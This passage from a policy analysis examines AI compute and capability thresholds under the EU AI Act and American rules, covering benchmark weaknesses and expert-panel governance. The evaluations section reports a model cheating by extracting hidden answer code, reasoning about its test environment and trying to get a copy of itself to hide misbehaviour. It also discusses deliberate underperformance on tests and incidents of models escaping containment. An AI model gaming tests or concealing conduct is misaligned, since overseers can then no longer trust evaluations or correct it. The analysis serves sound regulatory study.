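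The threshold also misses some capable models. Qwen-2.5 72B falls below it but scored like a model trained with nearly twice the compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably under 10^25 FLOP too. OpenAI's larger models bring it under the European rules anyway, but a company that made only models like the smaller ones might escape them.

### How far this resembles cocaine sentencing

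Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that extra scrutiny could fall on models no riskier than those below the threshold. This would be a disparate effect only if the models were comparable, which the Sentencing Commission had to show for crack and powder dealers. To claim unfair treatment, Mistral would have to show that its covered models pose risks similar to those of Qwen-2.5 72B, which is not covered. Benchmark scores provide some evidence, but a model that does well on school-style exams isn't necessarily good at helping someone attack a power grid, and tests of dangerous capabilities have their own difficulties.

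Companies that cross an AI threshold must write reports, run tests and improve their security, which is much less severe than the years in prison that can follow from crossing a drug threshold. A company can also avoid these requirements by training a smaller model, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the export limits.

For now, compute thresholds mainly catch the richest companies in the industry, whereas the crack thresholds mostly caught street-level sellers. If compute thresholds stay fixed while computation gets cheaper, they will reach smaller and smaller developers whose models are far behind the frontier. The rules would then resemble crack sentencing more closely, because they would impose the same duties on minor players as on major ones.

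AI compute thresholds can also hurt people who never appear in compliance records, because a dangerous model may be exempt if it was trained with too little compute. A reviewer who looked only at companies above the threshold would miss this harm and find strong reasons to raise the threshold.

### What an expert body would need to know

Nobody has records on AI models comparable to the files the Sentencing Commission received on every federal defendant, and developers have disclosed less as the models have become more important. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed or a company had trained a model that large without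 publishing how much compute it used.

Outsiders know more about companies' total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's. But the total doesn't show how much a company uses for training. Kumar and Manning rely on an estimate that 40% of AI computation in 2024 went to training, and they mention another that put the share at 90%.

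| What the body would need | What it would use it for | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of closed models from 2026 | Counting who is above each threshold | Estimates from hardware, cost or benchmark scores, often off by a factor of two or more |
| Compute split among the main run, reinforcement learning, artificial data and experiments | Deciding which computation the law should count | Companies' total computing power |
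| Test results for models just above and just below a threshold | Checking whether compute still tracks capability there | Public benchmarks, which mostly don't test for danger |
| Incidents involving models below the threshold | Finding dangerous models that the law misses | Voluntary reports |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of model | Predicting how fast each threshold will drift | Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year |
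| Compliance costs by size of company | Measuring who bears the burden | Almost nothing |

A regulator with legal powers could fill some of these gaps. Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A list based on developers' notifications would be much more reliable than estimates from benchmark scores, though it could still omit models whose developers never notified the Commission.

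The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents from developers, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside testing, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The office could use the same power to ask how much compute a developer used in training, if it needs the figure to check compliance. But the answers would go to the office, not to independent researchers such as the outside experts the European Commission (2025) consulted on compute thresholds.

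## Capability thresholds and the difficulty of measuring them

A developer's records show how much compute it used, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it, and the result depends on the questions, the scoring and the software that connects the model to the test. EU lawmakers still wanted such tests. In *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, they described the compute figure as an initial threshold that officials should supplement "with benchmarks and indicators for model capability".

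### A threshold defined by comparison

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that doesn't reach 10^25 FLOP can still qualify as carrying systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that the compute threshold was the most concrete of the three routes.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever those models improve, and a model can fall below it without changing. Under the drug laws, by contrast, possessing 28 grams of crack doesn't become a lesser offence when someone else is caught with more. The Act's definition also doesn't specify which models count as the most advanced or which tests to use.

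Passing the tests may not be enough, either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

### The Joint Research Centre proposal

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recruited 15 outside experts in 2024 to work out how officials could apply these rules. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a procedure for the capability test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The proposal represents their opinion, not the Commission's.

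1. An expert group chooses a basket of benchmarks. The study suggests six: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, in which a model uses tools to repair software or build machine-learning systems.
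2. Developers or the regulator run each model under identical instructions. On three of the tests they average three runs, because a model's answers vary.
3. The regulator combines the scores into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures most of the variation between models.
4. The regulator picks a reference model that it considers borderline. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.
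5. Weak models drop out early to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and low scores on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would spare it the rest. These cut-offs are only illustrative.
6. Every six months, the regulator updates the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models, using the first four benchmarks. They wrote each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplied it by the benchmark's weight, added up the results and subtracted 5.25. The table gives each benchmark's weight and the score of the reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

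| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5% |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 43.9% |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 47.6% |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2% |

GPT-4o's combined score was 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, scored at least that much.

Using these scores instead of the compute threshold would change which models are covered. Qwen-2.5 72B scored 1.11 and would be covered, although it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52 and would be exempt, although its training used nearly four times the threshold.

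Mistral Large missed the threshold with a score of 0.94, and three more percentage points on the mathematics test would have put it over. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about that size to all the scores, the ranking of the models hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the method is robust. But a regulator has to decide about individual models, and those next to the threshold can change places even when the overall ranking is stable.

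The trial also wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, third from last, because the model kept using up its token allowance before submitting an answer. In a real assessment, a regulator that missed this error would have exempted one of the models it most needed to examine. The study describes the trial as a proof of concept with known failures.

### Why the threshold needs constant upkeep

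The 1986 crack thresholds lasted 24 years. A capability threshold like this one would need new work every six months. Someone would have to notice when a benchmark has stopped distinguishing between models, find a replacement, check its answers and write new instructions, and a legislature can't do that by passing statutes.

Some of the choices aren't technical, including which model to use as the reference. Nine of the 33 models qualify when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two would if it were OpenAI's o1-preview. No experiment can show which reference is right, so the study leaves that choice to the enforcement authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds, and suggests an expert group for the benchmarks. This division would avoid the confusion in the 2008 ozone case, where the EPA's advisers hadn't made clear which parts of their advice were science and which were judgments about caution.

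Benchmarks quickly stop being useful for measuring capability. The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score, and it listed HumanEval as probably saturated by May 2025. About four months after the Commission published the study, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had released in August 2024, was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that test were broken.

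FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by specialists, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released that June fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the set. Within about three months, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claimed a score of 98% on the hardest tier, which left the corrected test nearly useless for ranking the best models. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, an arrangement that a regulator would probably want to avoid.

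Harder tests take longer to saturate but cost more. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run. Epoch AI's newer test uses mathematics problems that nobody had solved when it was assembled, and a model is allowed $300 and 72 hours for each one. Marking can also be expensive. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who spent two days at Harvard grading AI-written proofs. They accepted proofs with small, fixable flaws, but some answers were so close to the limit of what the graders would accept that the final scores depended partly on chance.

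### When the score moves and the model does not

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents a measure that looks better suited to a legal threshold than an exam mark. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, counting the length by how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

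Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its "50% time horizon".

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too flat and overstated the task length at which the strongest models succeed half the time. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, although METR hadn't retested the models.

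Other choices, which aren't mistakes, can matter more. METR tried several on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same method, treating every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 hours |
| Same method, adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Same method, without the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

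The model's time horizon is shorter in the second row, even though it is credited with more successes. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve flattens, which moves the halfway point to longer tasks. A law with a threshold of eight hours would have covered Opus 4.6 under the first two analyses and exempted it under the last two.

METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly stayed within its published margins of error, which are very wide. They are wide partly because METR has too few long tasks. In January 2026 it had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main developers warned that many people overstate its precision.

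Cheating caused a much larger discrepancy for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) published results in June. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

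Such attempts could reasonably be counted as failures, since the model didn't do the task. But breaking into a test environment takes skill, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks might consider it the test's most important result. Whichever rule a law adopted, the expert body would have to set it before seeing the scores, or companies and critics would argue for the rule that suited them.

The software around a model, known as a harness, can affect its score as much as the marking does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI designed. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. OpenAI's features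 preserve the model's private reasoning and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on the same two features, which its own products use. OpenAI argued that tests should match how people use its models. That is a good argument if the law concerns what a customer can do with a model. But the EU's definition requires comparing different companies' models, which is easier to do fairly with a common harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness.

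OpenAI's incentives would also change if a high score brought legal duties. The harness that gives 99.9% is better for advertising a model, but a company hoping to stay below a threshold would prefer the one that gives 62.7%.

### Deliberate failure and models that recognise tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected that some developers might try to score badly on purpose. They proposed banning companies from training models on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result, and using statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator could get a better result with the company's own stated methods, the regulator's result would count. They also hoped that companies would avoid low scores because customers would see them as a sign of a poor product. That deterrent is weaker if a company can publish a high score from one harness and report a lower one from another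 to the regulator.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if its developer didn't intend this, whereas a drug's weight doesn't change when it is measured. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This doesn't prove that the model hid any abilities. METR was somewhat reassured that such conduct was visible, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model was behaving better or just avoiding detection, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which they don't normally get before a release.

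### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have capability thresholds of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks and another for AI that improves itself, and Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 for novel chemical and biological weapons. These thresholds describe a danger, so they don't move when a rival releases a better model, unlike the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. In that respect they fit the harms regulators fear better. However, the company writes the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and can rewrite the policy later.

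For an outside check of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards, access to its raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. METR's own measurement had failed, so it based this conclusion on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

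METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood the approval as a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

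An independent body with legal powers could demand such evidence from every company and publish its conclusions without the companies' approval. It could also set the rules on cheating and harnesses in advance, and a company that disliked the result couldn't then change the threshold. Companies would still know their models better and could revise a policy within days, while even a review every six months might be too slow. Companies also find errors in the tests, as OpenAI did when its audits exposed the faults in both SWE-bench tests. A sensible body would use that work, but also check whether a company looks as hard for errors that make its models seem more dangerous.

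### Compute first, tests second

These problems strengthen the case for Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. Regulators can't test every model this carefully, and in mid-2025 a filter at 10^25 FLOP would have left them a few dozen to test instead of hundreds. They also need a criterion they can apply before a model is finished.

Such a filter misses ESM3, a protein-design model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3 because it could help with some steps towards a biological weapon. A lower compute threshold would cover the model, but the Joint Research Centre procedure would then probably exclude it at the first step, since a protein model doesn't need general knowledge and would do badly on MMLU-Pro.

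Models like ESM3 need to be tested for particular dangers. Another study in the same collection, the Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability tests with safety tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Many of those tests are still being developed. Until they are ready, officials using a two-stage filter also need a way to designate a model that both stages miss, as Article 51 allows.

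If the second-stage tests can only add duties, a model with a faulty low score still has the basic duties that come with its compute. If the tests can also exempt a model above the compute threshold, one faulty score could remove it from supervision altogether. A model can score low for many reasons unrelated to its capability, including a token limit or a harness that discards its reasoning. Cheating or contamination can also inflate scores, but that error only creates some unnecessary paperwork. A regulator should therefore require more evidence to exempt a model than to impose duties on one, and should repeat the tests itself under the settings that customers use.

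## The European Union's power to change its 10^25 threshold

If tests showed that 10^25 FLOP was the wrong threshold for such a filter, the European Commission could change it without a new law. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date. For expert advice, it has a study by outside researchers for its Joint Research Centre and a standing panel of 60 experts. By late November 2026, the Commission had apparently not used its power to change the threshold, although governments, researchers and industry had all asked it to.

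### How the number can change

Article 51(2) of the Act sets the 10^25 threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend it "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The word "shall" makes revision a duty, but the Commission judges when revision is necessary, and Article 51(3) sets no date for a review.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives two examples of developments that could require a change to the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. Recital 111 adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute hardly meets that standard for models close to 10^25 floating-point operations.

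A finding would have to pass through these steps to change the number:

1. Evidence reaches the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Recital 111 tells the office to consult scientists, industry and civil society.
2. The Commission decides whether a change is necessary. Article 51 doesn't require it to give reasons for leaving the number alone.
3. If it wants a change, it adopts a delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments.
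4. Under *Article 97*, either of them can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
5. If neither objects, the new number takes effect. They can speed this up by both telling the Commission that they won't object.

The last two steps resemble the waiting period for American sentencing guidelines, except that either Parliament or the Council can block the change alone, without a president's signature. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments.

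The U.S. Sentencing Commission both studies sentencing records and writes the amendment, whereas the EU's experts can only advise the European Commission, a political body that decides whether to start the process. The 10^25 threshold stays in place unless the European Commission acts to change it, and the change then takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### Corrections for single models

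The Commission can also correct the threshold's errors one model at a time. The European Commission's *Article 52* says a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model is still treated as posing systemic risk.

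This exception is narrow because a developer seems to need to show something unusual about its own model. The claim that models of this size are no longer dangerous is instead an argument for changing the threshold. A developer that notifies before training also has no model to test yet, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It could still compare the planned design with existing models.

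The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power covers only general-purpose models. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, these models show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A specialised protein-design model like ESM3 probably doesn't meet that definition, although *The Case for ESM3* argues that the Commission could designate it. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months or more after designation, but must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can amend the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act.

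The Commission can designate a single dangerous model faster than it can lower the threshold, because designation needs no waiting period. But each designation takes a separate investigation, and someone has to notice the model first. If the threshold misclassified hundreds of models, the Commission would have to change it.

### The study on compute thresholds

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published a study by Erben and colleagues on how to set and update the threshold. Lennart Heim, of Heim and Koessler, is one of them. The study gives its authors' opinion, not the Commission's. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks".

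Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that it alerts officials to the newest and most capable ones. A threshold with that purpose should rise as training runs grow. If the purpose were instead to cover every model with a given level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Their choice fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but as the threshold rose, it would stop covering older models that are no less dangerous than before.

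The argument from workload is stronger than the argument from risk. Erben and colleagues concede that nobody understands the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk well, so their view that older models are probably safe is a judgment. To estimate the workload, they forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The forecasts range from 25 models to 2,007, which would be far too many for an office that could comfortably assess 25.

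Their method for adjusting the threshold has three main aims:

- It should cover a fixed number of the models trained with the most compute, chosen after a study of the market.
- It should still do so at the end of each review period. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months should allow for a doubling.
- The regulator should have enough staff to assess the models it covers.

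If the threshold started at 10^26 and doubled every six months, it would reach 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two.

If the regulator's evaluations keep finding that covered models pose minimal risk, the threshold is probably too low. If a capability spreads to models trained with less compute, Erben and colleagues would have the regulator lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other legal powers, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. Since a training run usually takes two to six months, they also suggest that officials publish a non-binding forecast of the threshold, so that companies aren't surprised by a change partway through a run.

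They compare three ways of organising the updates.

| Method | How it works | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | A formula ties the number to the largest known training run, for example a tenth of it | Developers find it hard to plan; a leading company can influence the number through what it discloses; the formula ignores better algorithms |
| Regular reviews | Officials reconsider the number at fixed intervals, with advice from industry and technical experts | Companies can time their projects and disclosures around the review; a breakthrough may come between reviews |
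| Ongoing assessment | A permanent expert body follows the field and can act at any time | It needs staff and safeguards; a sudden change may surprise developers; companies can still time what they disclose |

The largest training run known to Epoch in July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the formula would set the threshold at a tenth of that, about 5 × 10^25, which is half the 10^26 the study recommends. If a company has secretly trained a larger model, the formula's result is too low, and nobody outside that company can tell by how much.

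Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment, because a permanent staff would build expertise that an occasional committee couldn't. In their summary, they also call for a review twice a year, led by the enforcement authority with advice from technical experts. The two ideas are compatible, since a permanent body could run the scheduled reviews and call an extra one after a breakthrough. Each review would examine the number of models covered, recent gains in capability, and evidence on algorithmic efficiency.

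The method fits poorly with Article 97 because, after a review, the new number would take effect only after three to six months for possible objections, and would then have to last another six. The Commission would therefore need to allow for nine to twelve months of growth, or roughly a three- to fivefold increase instead of a doubling. Setting a number that far ahead makes errors larger, whether the number is too high or too low.

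A higher threshold could also miss the models it is meant to cover. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, so in 2025 the proposed threshold might have exempted OpenAI's best model unless the Commission designated it. Erben and colleagues discuss the danger that developers will improve an existing model with further training that uses little compute instead of building a bigger one. They write that this would defeat compute thresholds entirely, but that they see no sign of it. GPT-5 probably outdid its predecessor with less compute, which looks like at least a partial sign.

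They acknowledge that their advice could quickly become outdated. Much of it rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and they write that a year earlier they would probably have recommended something else. The notifications that developers must send could provide better data. Erben and colleagues recommend that each developer calculate its compute both from its hardware and from the size of the model and its data. The two results normally agree within a factor of two. If they differed by more than a factor of ten, that would suggest the developer was hiding something.

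### The Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the Act created the Scientific Panel, the permanent body that comes closest to this idea. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*, applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply and two months before the Commission could enforce them.

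The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists "model classification" among the panel's subjects. The Commission also counts compute measurement among the panel's areas of expertise. Most of the 60 members are academics. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for capability tests. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

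The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests. They serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation doesn't let it dismiss them for unwelcome advice. On paper, they are better protected than the EPA's advisers were when they lost their seats by email. But members who want a second term need the Commission's approval within two years, while U.S. sentencing commissioners serve six-year terms.

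The panel also depends on the Commission for its daily work. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide its secretariat, and the Commission consults the chair and then chooses who works on each task. Members may investigate a subject on their own initiative, including whether 10^25 is the right threshold, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

What the panel can do depends on how many members agree:

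- Three can ask the chair to arrange a public-interest hearing with companies or other outsiders, whose conclusions the Commission must publish.
- A third, or 20 of the 60, can authorise a request for information from a developer.
- A majority, or 31, can send a "qualified alert" about a model.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether a request for information from the panel is necessary and proportionate. If the office refuses, it must tell the panel why. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents, but only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors (normally two) may see them, and only for a limited time. If the panel asked developers for their true training compute in order to advise on the threshold, normally only three members would see the figures, and the other 57 might have to vote on the advice without them.

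Under Article 90, the panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Within two weeks, the AI Office must open an investigation, begin other measures or close the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, so experts have a formal way to bring such models under the systemic-risk rules.

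The panel can issue an alert about a model, but it has no equivalent procedure for the threshold itself, so it can only advise on the 10^25 figure. The Commission must publish the opinions and recommendations the panel gives in its official tasks, except for confidential material. Critics could then ask why the Commission hadn't followed them, but the Commission doesn't have to answer.

### The dispute over raising it

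Pressure to change the threshold began before the panel existed. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and adding a way for developers to rebut the classification, though the Act already provides a narrow way to do so. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

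France and Germany argued about who bears the burden, and Erben and colleagues mainly about how many models a regulator can assess. Both arguments lead to a higher threshold, but the first requires evidence that covered European models are no riskier than exempt ones, while the second requires only a count of models and staff.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several laws, including the AI Act, but would not change the threshold. The CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

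Parliament and the Council adopted the AI part of the package as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. It delays many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in machinery, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation doesn't suspend the duties for general-purpose models. Legislators also kept the 10^25 threshold, which still appears in the Commission's updated version of Article 51.

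In February 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* an internal document in which the Commission set its priorities and postponed several measures, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

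The panel then turned to more urgent business, holding a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. Afterwards, members contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

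The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports discussions of model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It doesn't mention the compute threshold, though any member could have proposed it as a topic when the AI Office invited suggestions for future work.

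### Why the number has not moved

The best-documented explanation is that other work came first. The internal document of February 2026 listed the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models first, and a regulator that can't yet enforce its rules has good reason to fix that before changing who they cover. But the threshold review was apparently on the same list, so this explains a delay of some months better than the lack of any commitment.

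The loss-of-control incidents clearly took up the panel's time in the autumn of 2026, but they can't explain the delay during the previous year, when the Commission had already promised to brief governments on its plans and had received a recommended threshold.

Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. The conflict is real, but nothing in this reporting shows that the Commission delayed because of it. Predictability is a weak reason not to raise the number once, because a higher threshold would free developers from duties. It is a better reason not to lower the number or change it twice a year. Companies also can't plan easily when they expect a change but don't know when it will come.

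The panel's late appointment may have mattered. Its dates are documented, but it is only an inference that the Commission was waiting for the panel's advice. Article 51 doesn't require the panel's opinion, and the Joint Research Centre study was available eight months before the panel was appointed.

Disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold is the hardest explanation to assess, because no public record shows the Commission weighing the arguments for each. The governments and companies known to have lobbied all wanted a higher threshold, as did Erben and colleagues. The case for a lower one rests on the evidence about better algorithms. To choose between them, the Commission would have to decide whether to track the newest models or a fixed level of danger, and Article 51 requires only that the threshold "reflect the state of the art".

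## American review of AI thresholds, state and federal

The European Commission has the power to revise its AI threshold but hasn't used it. In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce held a similar power for less than fifteen months. California drafted two more such powers but in the end chose only yearly advice to its legislature.

### The federal threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The 10^26 threshold was to apply until the Secretary set another.

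The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 and kept the figure. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Secretary's power was strong, but it came from an executive order, which the next president could revoke without any evidence about compute.

The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order that introduced it. Inside Global Tech notes that California's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, had already copied it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggested that compute thresholds might spread because they offer an "easy" way to classify models. Three states and South Korea now use 10^26. Lawmakers who copy the figure from one another add no evidence that it is right, even though its wide use makes it look well established.

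### SB 1047 and the Board of Frontier Models

*Senate Bill No. 1047*, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A second threshold applied to developers who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

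Under the California bill, the Government Operations Agency "shall issue regulations to update" both compute figures by January 2027 and every year after that. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve any regulation before it took effect, but could not write new figures itself. If the agency issued no regulations, the original figures stayed in force. An earlier version of the bill assigned the updates to a Frontier Model Division that answered to the board.

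The board would have had nine members. The governor would have chosen five, subject to Senate confirmation. Three of these would have been experts, one each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the other two would have come from the AI industry and the open-source community. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. None could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But all nine would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor could have dismissed a majority of the board over an unwelcome vote. Unlike U.S. sentencing commissioners, the EPA's advisers can also be dismissed this way.

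SB 1047 would have required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This is the right kind of evidence for testing the premise that more compute means more danger. However, the requirement mentioned only covered models, so it didn't direct the agency to examine dangerous models that the threshold missed.

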